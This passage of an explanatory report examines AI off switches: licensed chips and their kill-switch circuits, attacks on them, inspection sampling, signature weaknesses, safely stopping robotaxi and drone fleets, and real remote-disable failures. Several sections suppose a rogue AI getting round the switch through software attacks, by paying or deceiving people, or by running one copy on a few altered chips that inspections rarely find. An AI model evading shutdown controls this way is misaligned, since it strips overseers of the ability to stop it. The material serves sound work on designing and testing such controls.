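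*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, looked for a way to weaken an AI without stopping the whole processor. Malek removed parts of a simulated processor's memory system to see which cuts slowed AI work most, then designed a circuit that can make one of the effective cuts while the processor is running. The circuit might let an operator reduce a suspicious model's abilities while investigating it, but it too exists only as a design.

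Location checks are much further along. Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud as reference points, so a regulator might not need to build its own network.

Scher and Thiergart expected a full system to take two to four years, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates about one year, and an estimate cited by Transformer was as short as six months. The wide use of Nvidia's own tracking tool supports the shorter estimates.

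The running costs also look manageable, because they are tiny compared with the value of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The server estimate is well above the one Ansari cites, which is under $1 million over several years, mainly because it assumes hundreds of servers instead of dozens.

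Trade associations still want location checks validated "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide without first deploying it. Nvidia's growing use of its tool may resolve the dispute over location checks, but it won't provide evidence about off switches, because a chip that fails a location check keeps working.

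### Chips that would stay outside the scheme

A rule for new chips would leave the old ones running. Petrie's calculations assume that an accelerator stays in use for five years. Suppose that from tomorrow every new accelerator needed a license, and that the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are in operation were spread evenly across ages from zero to five years. Then:

unlicensed chips left = 16 million × (1 − years since the rule began ÷ 5)

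After two years, 9.6 million would be left. After four years, 3.2 million would remain, with enough memory for nearly 180,000 copies of Kimi K3's weights. The real numbers would probably be higher, because sales have grown so quickly that most of today's chips are young, and manufacturers will sell many more before any switch is ready.

Old chips may also outlast the five years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that owners replace about nine in every 2,000 export-controlled chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, nearly 98% would still work after five years. Companies mostly retire accelerators because newer ones are better, and they can resell the old ones. A licensing scheme would therefore need to buy back or destroy old chips, or at least keep a register that recorded each new owner.

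Gomes argues that partial coverage is acceptable during a transition, noting that governments phased out leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals over many years while old equipment stayed in use. The comparison works fairly well for large training runs, since collecting tens of thousands of old chips in one place would be difficult and conspicuous. It works badly for shutting down a finished model, because a rogue AI could keep running on a few dozen unlicensed chips, whereas most of the pollution is gone even if 10% of cars still burn leaded gasoline.

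A firmware update could in theory add these controls to existing accelerators, and Petrie proposed this as the fastest route. But Scher and Thiergart think the H100's firmware protection is probably too weak, so new chips could be needed anyway. Smugglers would also have no reason to install the update.

Consumer graphics cards are another gap. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming cards and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. If the rule covered only data center accelerators, these cards would become more attractive to anyone avoiding a license. Covering gaming cards too would require a regulator to license machines in millions of homes.

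Chip-level controls would mostly not cover phones and robots either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, describes the H100's security features as a poor fit for edge devices, which lack comparable accelerators. Many phones have their own security hardware, and Ansari thinks a design from the chip company Arm might one day help monitor AI on edge devices. But researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the security hardware of small devices, so Ansari warns against assuming that protection designed for a data center would work as well elsewhere.

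A rule written for data center accelerators would also miss the computers in robotaxis and drones. Governments may be especially unwilling to extend the rule to military machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could learn to check one another's data centers within a few years with serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Chip licensing probably won't cover armed drones, which are among the machines people would most want to stop.

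### Who might attack the switch

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation systems. How much this matters for an off switch depends on who has the chips and how many they need.

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop these attacks. Well-funded criminal groups and other private organizations could also attack the hardware of selected chips, especially in a country whose government left them alone. Governments with specialist laboratories could alter almost any individual chip, but even they could hardly afford to alter thousands. A government would do more damage by tampering with the chip's design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have the same hidden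 weakness.

A rogue AI would normally be limited to software attacks, like a company avoiding fees, but it might be as skilled as a government's hackers. It might also pay people to handle the hardware or deceive them into doing so. Signed firmware that would stop an ordinary company may therefore not stop a rogue AI.

Some weaknesses may have technical fixes. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identified chips by the quirks of their hardware instead of a stored key, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. This could make a register of chips more trustworthy, but it wouldn't make an off switch harder to remove.

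### Tamper-evident chips and inspections

Ansari thinks designers should aim for tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find, rather than tamper-proof chips, whose switch would keep working whatever the owner did. To deter companies and private groups, breaking the switch would only need to cost more than obeying the rules. A government could probably afford to break it, but would have to expect inspectors to notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on a similar principle. It can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material, but it tries to detect any diversion.

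This is a sensible standard for a treaty, where a government might obey because it fears being caught. It is less reassuring in an emergency, because evidence of tampering does not stop the AI running on the chip, so inspectors would have to find the altered chips beforehand.

How many chips they would need to examine depends on how many the owner has altered. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and the owner has altered 1% of them. If inspectors pick 300 at random and can always recognize tampering, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip:

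1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

If the owner has altered only 18 chips, enough to hold one copy of Kimi K3, the same inspection would have about a 5% chance of finding any of them. Inspectors would have to examine roughly 15,000 chips to raise that chance to 95%. Random inspections are therefore much better at detecting a secret training program than at detecting one hidden copy of a model.

Inspectors also have to be sure they are looking at the right equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper recommends checking that the equipment runs. It also suggests ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips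 within 24 to 48 hours to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where trained staff could examine them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that cameras and sealed server enclosures could add protection around the chip. An owner would then have to get past both to reach the switch. These measures could also protect existing accelerators, so inspectors could use them years before any new chip was ready. But they work only at sites that inspectors know about.

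### Petrie's case for many blocks

Petrie is more optimistic about the chip itself. In computer security, an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of independent security blocks reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to get past every one.

For example, suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of getting past any one block, and the chip has 10,000 blocks. The chance of getting past all of them is:

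0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

The attacker would ruin thousands of chips for each one unlocked. But this calculation assumes a single working block is enough to make the chip useless. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie writes that an attacker would need to disable the majority of the blocks. If a chip could do useful work even when 1% of its blocks had not been disabled, an attacker with a 99.9% success rate per block would almost always unlock it. This tolerance matters more than the exact number of blocks, and engineers could measure it on a test chip.

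The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. A mistake in their shared design could let an attacker past all of them. Petrie would therefore put several different kinds of block on each chip and have auditors take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks can stay as small as planned. Makers of payment cards have learned that protection against physical attacks takes up extra space, and Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for it. Still, even if the protection doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would fill only about 1% of an H100.

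A bigger problem for shutdown is that Petrie's design is meant to stop unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, and the main adversary in the paper is a secret private project with about $1 billion. Someone who unlocked a few hundred chips would not defeat that goal, but could run several copies of Kimi K3. Embedded blocks might therefore keep a rogue AI from growing enormously, but not eliminate it.

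### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

Anyone who could forge the regulator's digital signature on a license could keep chips running without permission, no matter how well the blocks resisted physical attack. Petrie's main design uses a common signature method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in one company's software. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

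The companies did not name the affected cryptography or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA or could let someone forge a chip license.

The announcement does make one of Petrie's choices look riskier. Petrie would build the regulator's public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody could replace it. But a permanent circuit couldn't switch to a new signature method if somebody broke the old one, so the off switch would have to rely on the same method for as long as the chip stayed in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster and to make their algorithms easier to replace.

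Petrie anticipated this danger and recommended putting several signature methods on the same chip, including some that resist quantum computers. If half the blocks used ECDSA and the other half used a post-quantum method, somebody who could forge ECDSA signatures would unlock only half of them. But the post-quantum blocks would probably need larger circuits, and newer methods have had less testing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no systems in use, but it shows why a chip should not depend on one new method either.

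Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. The block and the regulator share a secret list of 10,000 random bits. To renew a license, the block picks 50 positions on the list at random, and the regulator sends back the bits at those positions. A mathematical discovery wouldn't help anyone guess the rest of the list. But each license reveals part of it, so Petrie would have these blocks renew monthly instead of daily. They would make a good backup in case someone forged signatures, but on their own they could leave a dangerous AI running for weeks.

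### Testing a manufactured chip

The most useful next step would be to manufacture a few thousand accelerators with a switch and pay independent teams to attack them. The teams should have the full design, because a hostile government might have stolen it. They would report how many chips they unlocked, how many they ruined, and how much each success cost. If unlocking a chip cost more than buying another one, the switch would probably deter commercial smugglers, but unlocking would have to cost far more to deter somebody who needed only 18 chips.

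A separate team should let a capable AI control all the software on a server with these chips, then refuse to renew the licenses and see whether the AI can keep the chips running. Ansari's three kinds of adversary do not cover this case. The manufacturer should also run thousands of the chips on ordinary work for a year and count how often a faulty block stops an honest user's machine.

Good results would settle much of the argument about how strong the controls are, at least for that design, though cryptographers would still need to know which algorithms the December discoveries affect. The results would not help control the millions of accelerators already in use. A government that wanted a working off switch before the early 2030s would have to rely mainly on finding those machines and controlling the buildings that house them.

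## Can a robot fleet be stopped without causing harm?

Chip licensing would probably miss most robots, so stopping them would require acting on the machines themselves. Factory workers safely stop single robots every day, but a fleet on public roads or in the air is much harder to stop safely because some of its machines will be in places where stopping is dangerous. Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Neither event was an attempt to shut down an AI, but they are the best evidence so far of what a fleet-wide stop would do.

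### Stop categories and emergency stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The descriptions below draw on the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, and *Stop Category* by wenglor, a German sensor company.

| Category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once, and on a robot arm each joint brakes as fast as possible | Yes |
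| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the motors keep their power | No |

A category 0 stop has few ways to fail because it doesn't need software to control how the machine slows down. But a robot arm can leave its programmed path while braking and hit something nearby. Machines without strong brakes keep coasting, and Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, warns users to keep people away until the movement ends.

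In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path but depends on its control system for a moment longer. A timer can limit that dependence by cutting the power after a set delay. This is useful if the robot's software has gone wrong, because the software can't extend the short time it has to stop the arm neatly.

Another standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of emergency stops, which usually have a red button. One person's action must be enough to trigger the stop, according to Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives. Resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the emergency stop as a backup to the fences, sensors and speed limits that are supposed to keep people out of danger.

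An emergency stop acts on a robot's motors, so its computer and network connection may stay on. If a rogue AI controlled the robot, pressing the button would stop the arm but not necessarily the AI. If the AI was running on the robot's own computer, somebody would also have to turn off that computer.

The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a major revision of the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new version states more explicitly how reliable a robot's safety functions, including its stops, must be. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, because an intruder who could change a robot's safety settings could make it dangerous. But ISO's proposal for a separate standard on self-balancing machines points out that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots that move around.

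### When cutting the power is dangerous

A factory arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it stops moving. Many other robots need to finish a movement first.

| Machine | If the power goes off at once | A safer stop |
|---|---|---|
| Walking humanoid | It falls | Kneel or sit, then cut the power |
| Quadcopter drone | It drops | Land, then cut the power |
| Robotaxi | It may block the road | Pull over, park and let the passengers out |
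| Surgical robot | Its instruments may stay inside the patient | Hold still until the surgeon takes over |
| Care robot lifting a patient | The patient may fall or hang in the air | Set the patient down first |

A drone that loses power 100 meters up hits the ground about four and a half seconds later. Without air resistance, it would be going about 160 kilometers an hour. The same drone can land gently in a minute or two, but only if its flight software still works and follows commands.

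Humanoids have a similar problem because they have to keep adjusting their balance, even when standing still. Novanta, which is helping to write a safety standard for such machines, asks how to design safety systems for robots that can lose stability. A robot that needs two seconds to kneel has to keep balancing throughout. In a loss of control, the software that should perform this gentle stop might be what has gone wrong. Designers could reduce the risk by giving the robot a simple balance controller that the AI planning its work can't alter.

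Existing rules offer little guidance. A report by the engineering society IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without actively balancing. The planned standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft under expert review in June 2026. Novanta writes that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication seems likely around mid-2028.

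According to ISO's public summary, the draft standard covers industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or other supports. The summary doesn't give a stopping rule, so it is unclear whether the standard will require humanoids to kneel before losing power or allow a controlled fall. Either way, it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

### Local stops and fleet-wide stops

A stop button on the machine works without a network, but somebody has to be close enough to press it. That is a reasonable requirement in a factory. On the road, a bystander cannot press a button on a robotaxi moving at 60 kilometers an hour, and stopping hundreds of cars this way would take hundreds of people who knew where the cars were.

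A fleet operator can instead send every car an order to stop. The order can arrive within seconds, but it needs a mobile connection, working servers and someone at the company to decide to send it. A rogue AI that controlled those servers might block the order. Any fleet-wide off switch therefore also depends on what each machine does when it loses contact.

Engineers design automated vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition" when they can't continue a trip. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the car and the fault, the car might park at the curb or stop in its lane. Losing a remote connection doesn't always make the car stop, since it may be able to finish the trip alone.

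Countries are still settling the rules. A draft regulation for approving automated driving systems will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months, according to a United Nations notice (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the draft's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording is arguably more accurate, since a car that has stopped in the fast lane is still in danger of being hit.

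Many consumer drones return home when they lose their operator's signal. The drone climbs to a preset height, uses satellite navigation to reach its takeoff point, and lands. Depending on the settings, it may instead land where it is or hover and wait. All of these responses depend on the drone's own flight computer. A hovering drone still has to come down when its battery runs low.

Test ranges use a harsher method, called flight termination, for some large drones and rockets. A receiver, often with its own battery, can cut the engine or otherwise bring the vehicle down inside an area cleared of people. Because this equipment is separate from the flight computer, it can work even when the flight software doesn't. Flight termination would be a poor choice for delivery drones over a city, where there is no empty area below.

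### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of nearly two stalls per car. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) quote these figures from Waymo. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stalls with the number of cars.

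The cars still had power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road.

If every car in a fleet asks for help at the same moment, the time needed to answer them all is roughly:

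time to clear the queue = cars per remote worker × time per request

If each request takes two minutes, the queue clears in six minutes with three cars per worker and 80 minutes with 40 cars per worker. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it had for its fleet, so outsiders can't do this calculation for the real event.

The car eventually drove on in 96% of the stoppages. The other 4%, about 64 cases, is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also reports that some robotaxis blocked one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

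The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars got in its way. Firefighters at the substation had to move one car to make room for other crews. A second blocked a crew going to another fire. A third delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also blocked seven of the city's transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatch center was handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

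Waymo told state regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's three cases are consistent with that description. But the city thinks its records miss many problems, because its staff had more urgent work than reporting them.

Waymo's suspension of service shows that an off switch may not clear the streets quickly, even when the owner gives the order and the connection apparently works. According to the city, Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The streets still took hours to clear, and the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. Gridlock was partly to blame, since a car can't pull over if other traffic is in the way. A city might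 well have gridlock during an AI emergency too.

Waymo says it has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

In April 2026 California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. Local emergency officials can mark an area as closed, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of being notified, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also be able to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and provide access to a manual override. These rules should help with the worst problems of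 December 2025, but a fleet can still be moved out of an area only if the company can reach its cars and the cars carry out the instruction.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stationary cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

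FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return, describes one passenger's experience. The car stopped soon after setting off, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out. The door opened normally. Getting out is reasonable on a quiet street, but on an elevated road at night it could be more dangerous than staying in the car.

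Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure, and Baidu had not explained it publicly by early September. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking one hundred days since the event, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This account fits what the passenger heard, but it isn't an official finding.

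If this explanation is right, the Wuhan incident was an accidental test of a dead-man's switch on a robot fleet. Around 100 cars lost their connection and stopped by themselves, as such a switch is meant to make them do. But they didn't reach a safe state, because they stopped in traffic and stayed there. Deliberately shutting down the same cars would presumably have been no safer.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and cars returned to some outer districts about four months later. The national government also stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). Approvals had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

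China then published its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. It specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk maneuver, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). 数智研究社 reports that a June draft required cars to use their on-board systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help.

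Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles also cover recovery. If a driverless car gets stuck, someone must set out for it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer can normally oversee one car, or up to three with approval. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

A car that can operate without its cloud connection is safer in a network outage but harder to stop by cutting that connection. One compromise would be for the car to drive to a safe place and park if it stays disconnected for long enough. That would probably have kept most of Wuhan's roads open. But parking this way relies on the driving software, so it might fail if that software is the reason the car needs to be stopped. A separate circuit could apply the brakes as a last resort, at the risk of stopping the car in a traffic lane.

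### Deactivating autonomous weapons

Armies have another reason to avoid a dead-man's switch. If a weapon stopped working whenever it lost contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming its radio link.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, relies mainly on design requirements and human control. The January 2023 version requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further operator input before continuing. The directive also applies the department's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

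The original 2012 directive included a lost-contact rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If such a weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it must not choose new targets by itself. The directive defines fully autonomous weapons as able to select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so losing contact with one does not necessarily end its mission.

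The directive requires a way to deactivate a weapon, but it doesn't specify how quickly the weapon must shut down or require a single command that would stop a whole fleet. A deactivation order can't reach a weapon that has no working communications link.

The alternative may be to destroy the machine. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it left Afghan airspace. This worked for one large aircraft that the Air Force could track. Stopping hundreds of small drones would require a different method, such as the microwave weapons that armies have tested at short range.

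### On-board computers and batteries

If Waymo's remote systems had gone down entirely during the San Francisco blackout, some cars would probably have kept driving while others were stuck at junctions waiting for a response. An official who turned off a data center to stop a similar fleet could not be sure whether a given car would keep driving or stop.

A robot with its own computer can run until its battery is empty:

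running time = energy left ÷ power used

A small drone typically flies for about half an hour, so its battery may run out before a government has decided what to do. A robotaxi with 60 kilowatt-hours left could drive for more than eight hours in slow city traffic if it used 7 kilowatts, including 2 kilowatts for its computers and air conditioning. It could stand still with those systems on for 30 hours.

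The owner or a utility could keep a fleet from recharging by cutting power to its depots. Most of the cars would then stop within a day or so, even if they didn't respond to commands, but they might stop anywhere. After fireworks in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio. Some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours.

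Towing a whole fleet would take much longer. If a city had 20 tow trucks available and each could remove two cars an hour, clearing 829 cars would take about 21 hours. A car that parks before its battery runs out doesn't need a tow truck urgently.

### Testing a fleet-wide stop

San Francisco has asked California's regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans and practice them with the city, on the road where necessary. It wants the requirements to increase with fleet size. An operator could use one of these exercises to test stopping its entire fleet.

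On a quiet night, the company could order 300 empty cars to stop and not tell its remote staff beforehand. It would record how many cars obeyed, how long they took, where they ended up and how many needed a person to move them. In another test, the company could cut the cars' connection to its servers instead of sending an order. On a closed track, engineers could also test whether a separate braking circuit stops a car whose driving software ignores the command.

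A small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 100 cars all stopped correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence:

0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05

In a fleet of 829 cars, a 3% failure rate would mean about 25 didn't stop. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, or less than one car, would take roughly 3,000 successful stops. Ten tests of 300 cars could provide that many, but the calculation assumes that cars fail independently. Cars that share software and a cloud service can all fail together, so the operator would have to repeat the test after major updates and under different kinds of outage.

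Makers of humanoid robots could do something similar by triggering stops while their robots walk, climb stairs or carry loads, then publishing how many fell. Drone operators could test stops over empty ground.

For robotaxis, the most useful result would be the share of cars that reached the curb after losing their connection. If nearly all did within a few minutes, a dead-man's switch would be a reasonable requirement. If one in five stopped in a traffic lane, a city might do better to keep the cars moving and bring them in a few at a time, as long as it could still trust the software driving them.

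## How do remote switches fail or get misused?

Nobody yet runs a remote off switch for AI chips on a large scale, but other industries already use machines that can be disabled remotely, including satellite modems, office computers, harvesters, solar equipment and buses. Nvidia warned that hackers would exploit a switch in its chips, while supporters of chip licensing hope that one would stop machines in the wrong hands, and both have happened with other equipment.

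### Attacks on Viasat and Stryker

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides internet access across Europe. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), by the network's owner, Viasat, describes large numbers of modems dropping off the network over about 45 minutes. The attack hit most of the active modems in Ukraine and many in other countries. The European Union blamed Russia in a declaration that appears in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). The German Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) also describes disruption to maintenance in Germany's wind industry.

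A satellite outage cut off the German manufacturer Enercon's remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Enercon was not the target. Its turbines kept generating in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output through a separate connection.

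Viasat says the network was largely stable again within hours, but the modems took much longer to restore. A factory reset could fix them, but Viasat often found it more efficient to send new ones and had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Enercon's technicians had to replace hardware at the turbines. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that after almost four weeks, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off. Enercon needed nearly eight weeks to reconnect 95% of the turbines, according to EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

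The turbines caused no blackout because they didn't need the satellite link to run. If Enercon had built them to stop when they lost contact, the attack could have taken up to 11 gigawatts of generating capacity off Europe's grids on the morning a war began. A dead-man's switch on AI chips would create the same risk of a mass shutdown unless the chips could run for a while without contact.

In a more recent attack, hackers used a company's own remote controls against it. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that somebody remotely wiped tens of thousands of employee devices at Stryker, a medical technology company. Handala, a pro-Palestinian hacking group, claimed responsibility. The security company SOCRadar cites public reports that the attackers wiped about 80,000 devices within hours on March 11, 2026. Six days later,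 Stryker's electronic ordering systems were still offline, and customers had to order through sales representatives.

The attack makes the supporters' comparison with wiping a lost phone less reassuring, but Stryker says its medical products kept working. SOCRadar attributes this largely to the separation between the company's office computers and its products. An off switch for AI could likewise have separate controls for chips in hospitals and chips in training clusters.

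### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

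Withdrawing the update protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. Delta Air Lines said its staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand. It canceled more than 7,000 flights, and the US Department of Transportation estimated that the cancellations affected over half a million passengers, according to Fortune (2024). Other big airlines had nearly recovered four days before Delta did. Delta ran about 60% of its critical applications on Windows, and its system for assigning crews to flights took especially long to restore. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

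CrowdStrike had run automated checks on the update, but a bug in the checking software let the error through. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked as expected. The company promised to send future updates to a small group of machines and watch for trouble before sending them to the rest.

A regulator could stage routine changes to chip licenses by sending each one to 1% of chips and waiting a day before sending it to the rest. It couldn't stage an emergency order to stop a dangerous AI, because the delay might let the AI copy itself elsewhere. The regulator would have to find faults in the shutdown process beforehand, by regularly stopping and restarting small groups of chips whose owners had agreed to it.

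### Stolen harvesters and blocked inverters

The clearest success for a remote lock comes from the war in Ukraine. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister report in CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that some of the machines traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

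The account of stolen John Deere harvesters being locked remotely relies mainly on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said its stolen machines had been locked, which adds some support. Neither report establishes who sent the commands to the John Deere harvesters, how quickly they worked or how many of the 27 machines they reached. There were no reports of harm to other users.

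The lock worked across a border and in territory the owners couldn't enter, which is what supporters of chip switches hope for. But the thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and the contact said they had found consultants to try to get around the lock. The harvesters also had a working connection, whereas a smuggler could keep a chip offline.

The solar inverters that stopped working in November 2024 are a closer parallel to chip licensing. (An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the alternating current that homes and the grid use.) Owners in the United States found their inverters disabled, with an on-screen message telling them to contact their dealer. Deye, the Chinese manufacturer, said in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and that these had failed the check without anyone at Deye intervening. Deye said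 the inverters lacked US safety certification and that its contracts barred distributors from selling such products in the US.

Accounts conflict on the scale of the shutdown. Deye said that "a few inverters" had displayed the message, all in the United States. Reuters' sources, as relayed by Utility Dive, said that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* names two more countries. Nobody has published a reliable count or said how long the shutdown took to spread.

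By Deye's account, the mechanism worked as designed, but households lost their solar power, and some may not have known about the sales restriction. Deye said it couldn't support devices in a country where it doesn't sell them. Sol-Ark, an American company whose inverters contain Deye hardware, denied responsibility and offered affected households discounted replacements until the end of the year. A chip licensing body would face similar cases, such as a university that had unknowingly bought smuggled accelerators. It would need to let honest owners appeal before their machines stopped.

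BornCity also reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working, a gap that expiring chip licenses would close.

### Norway's bus test

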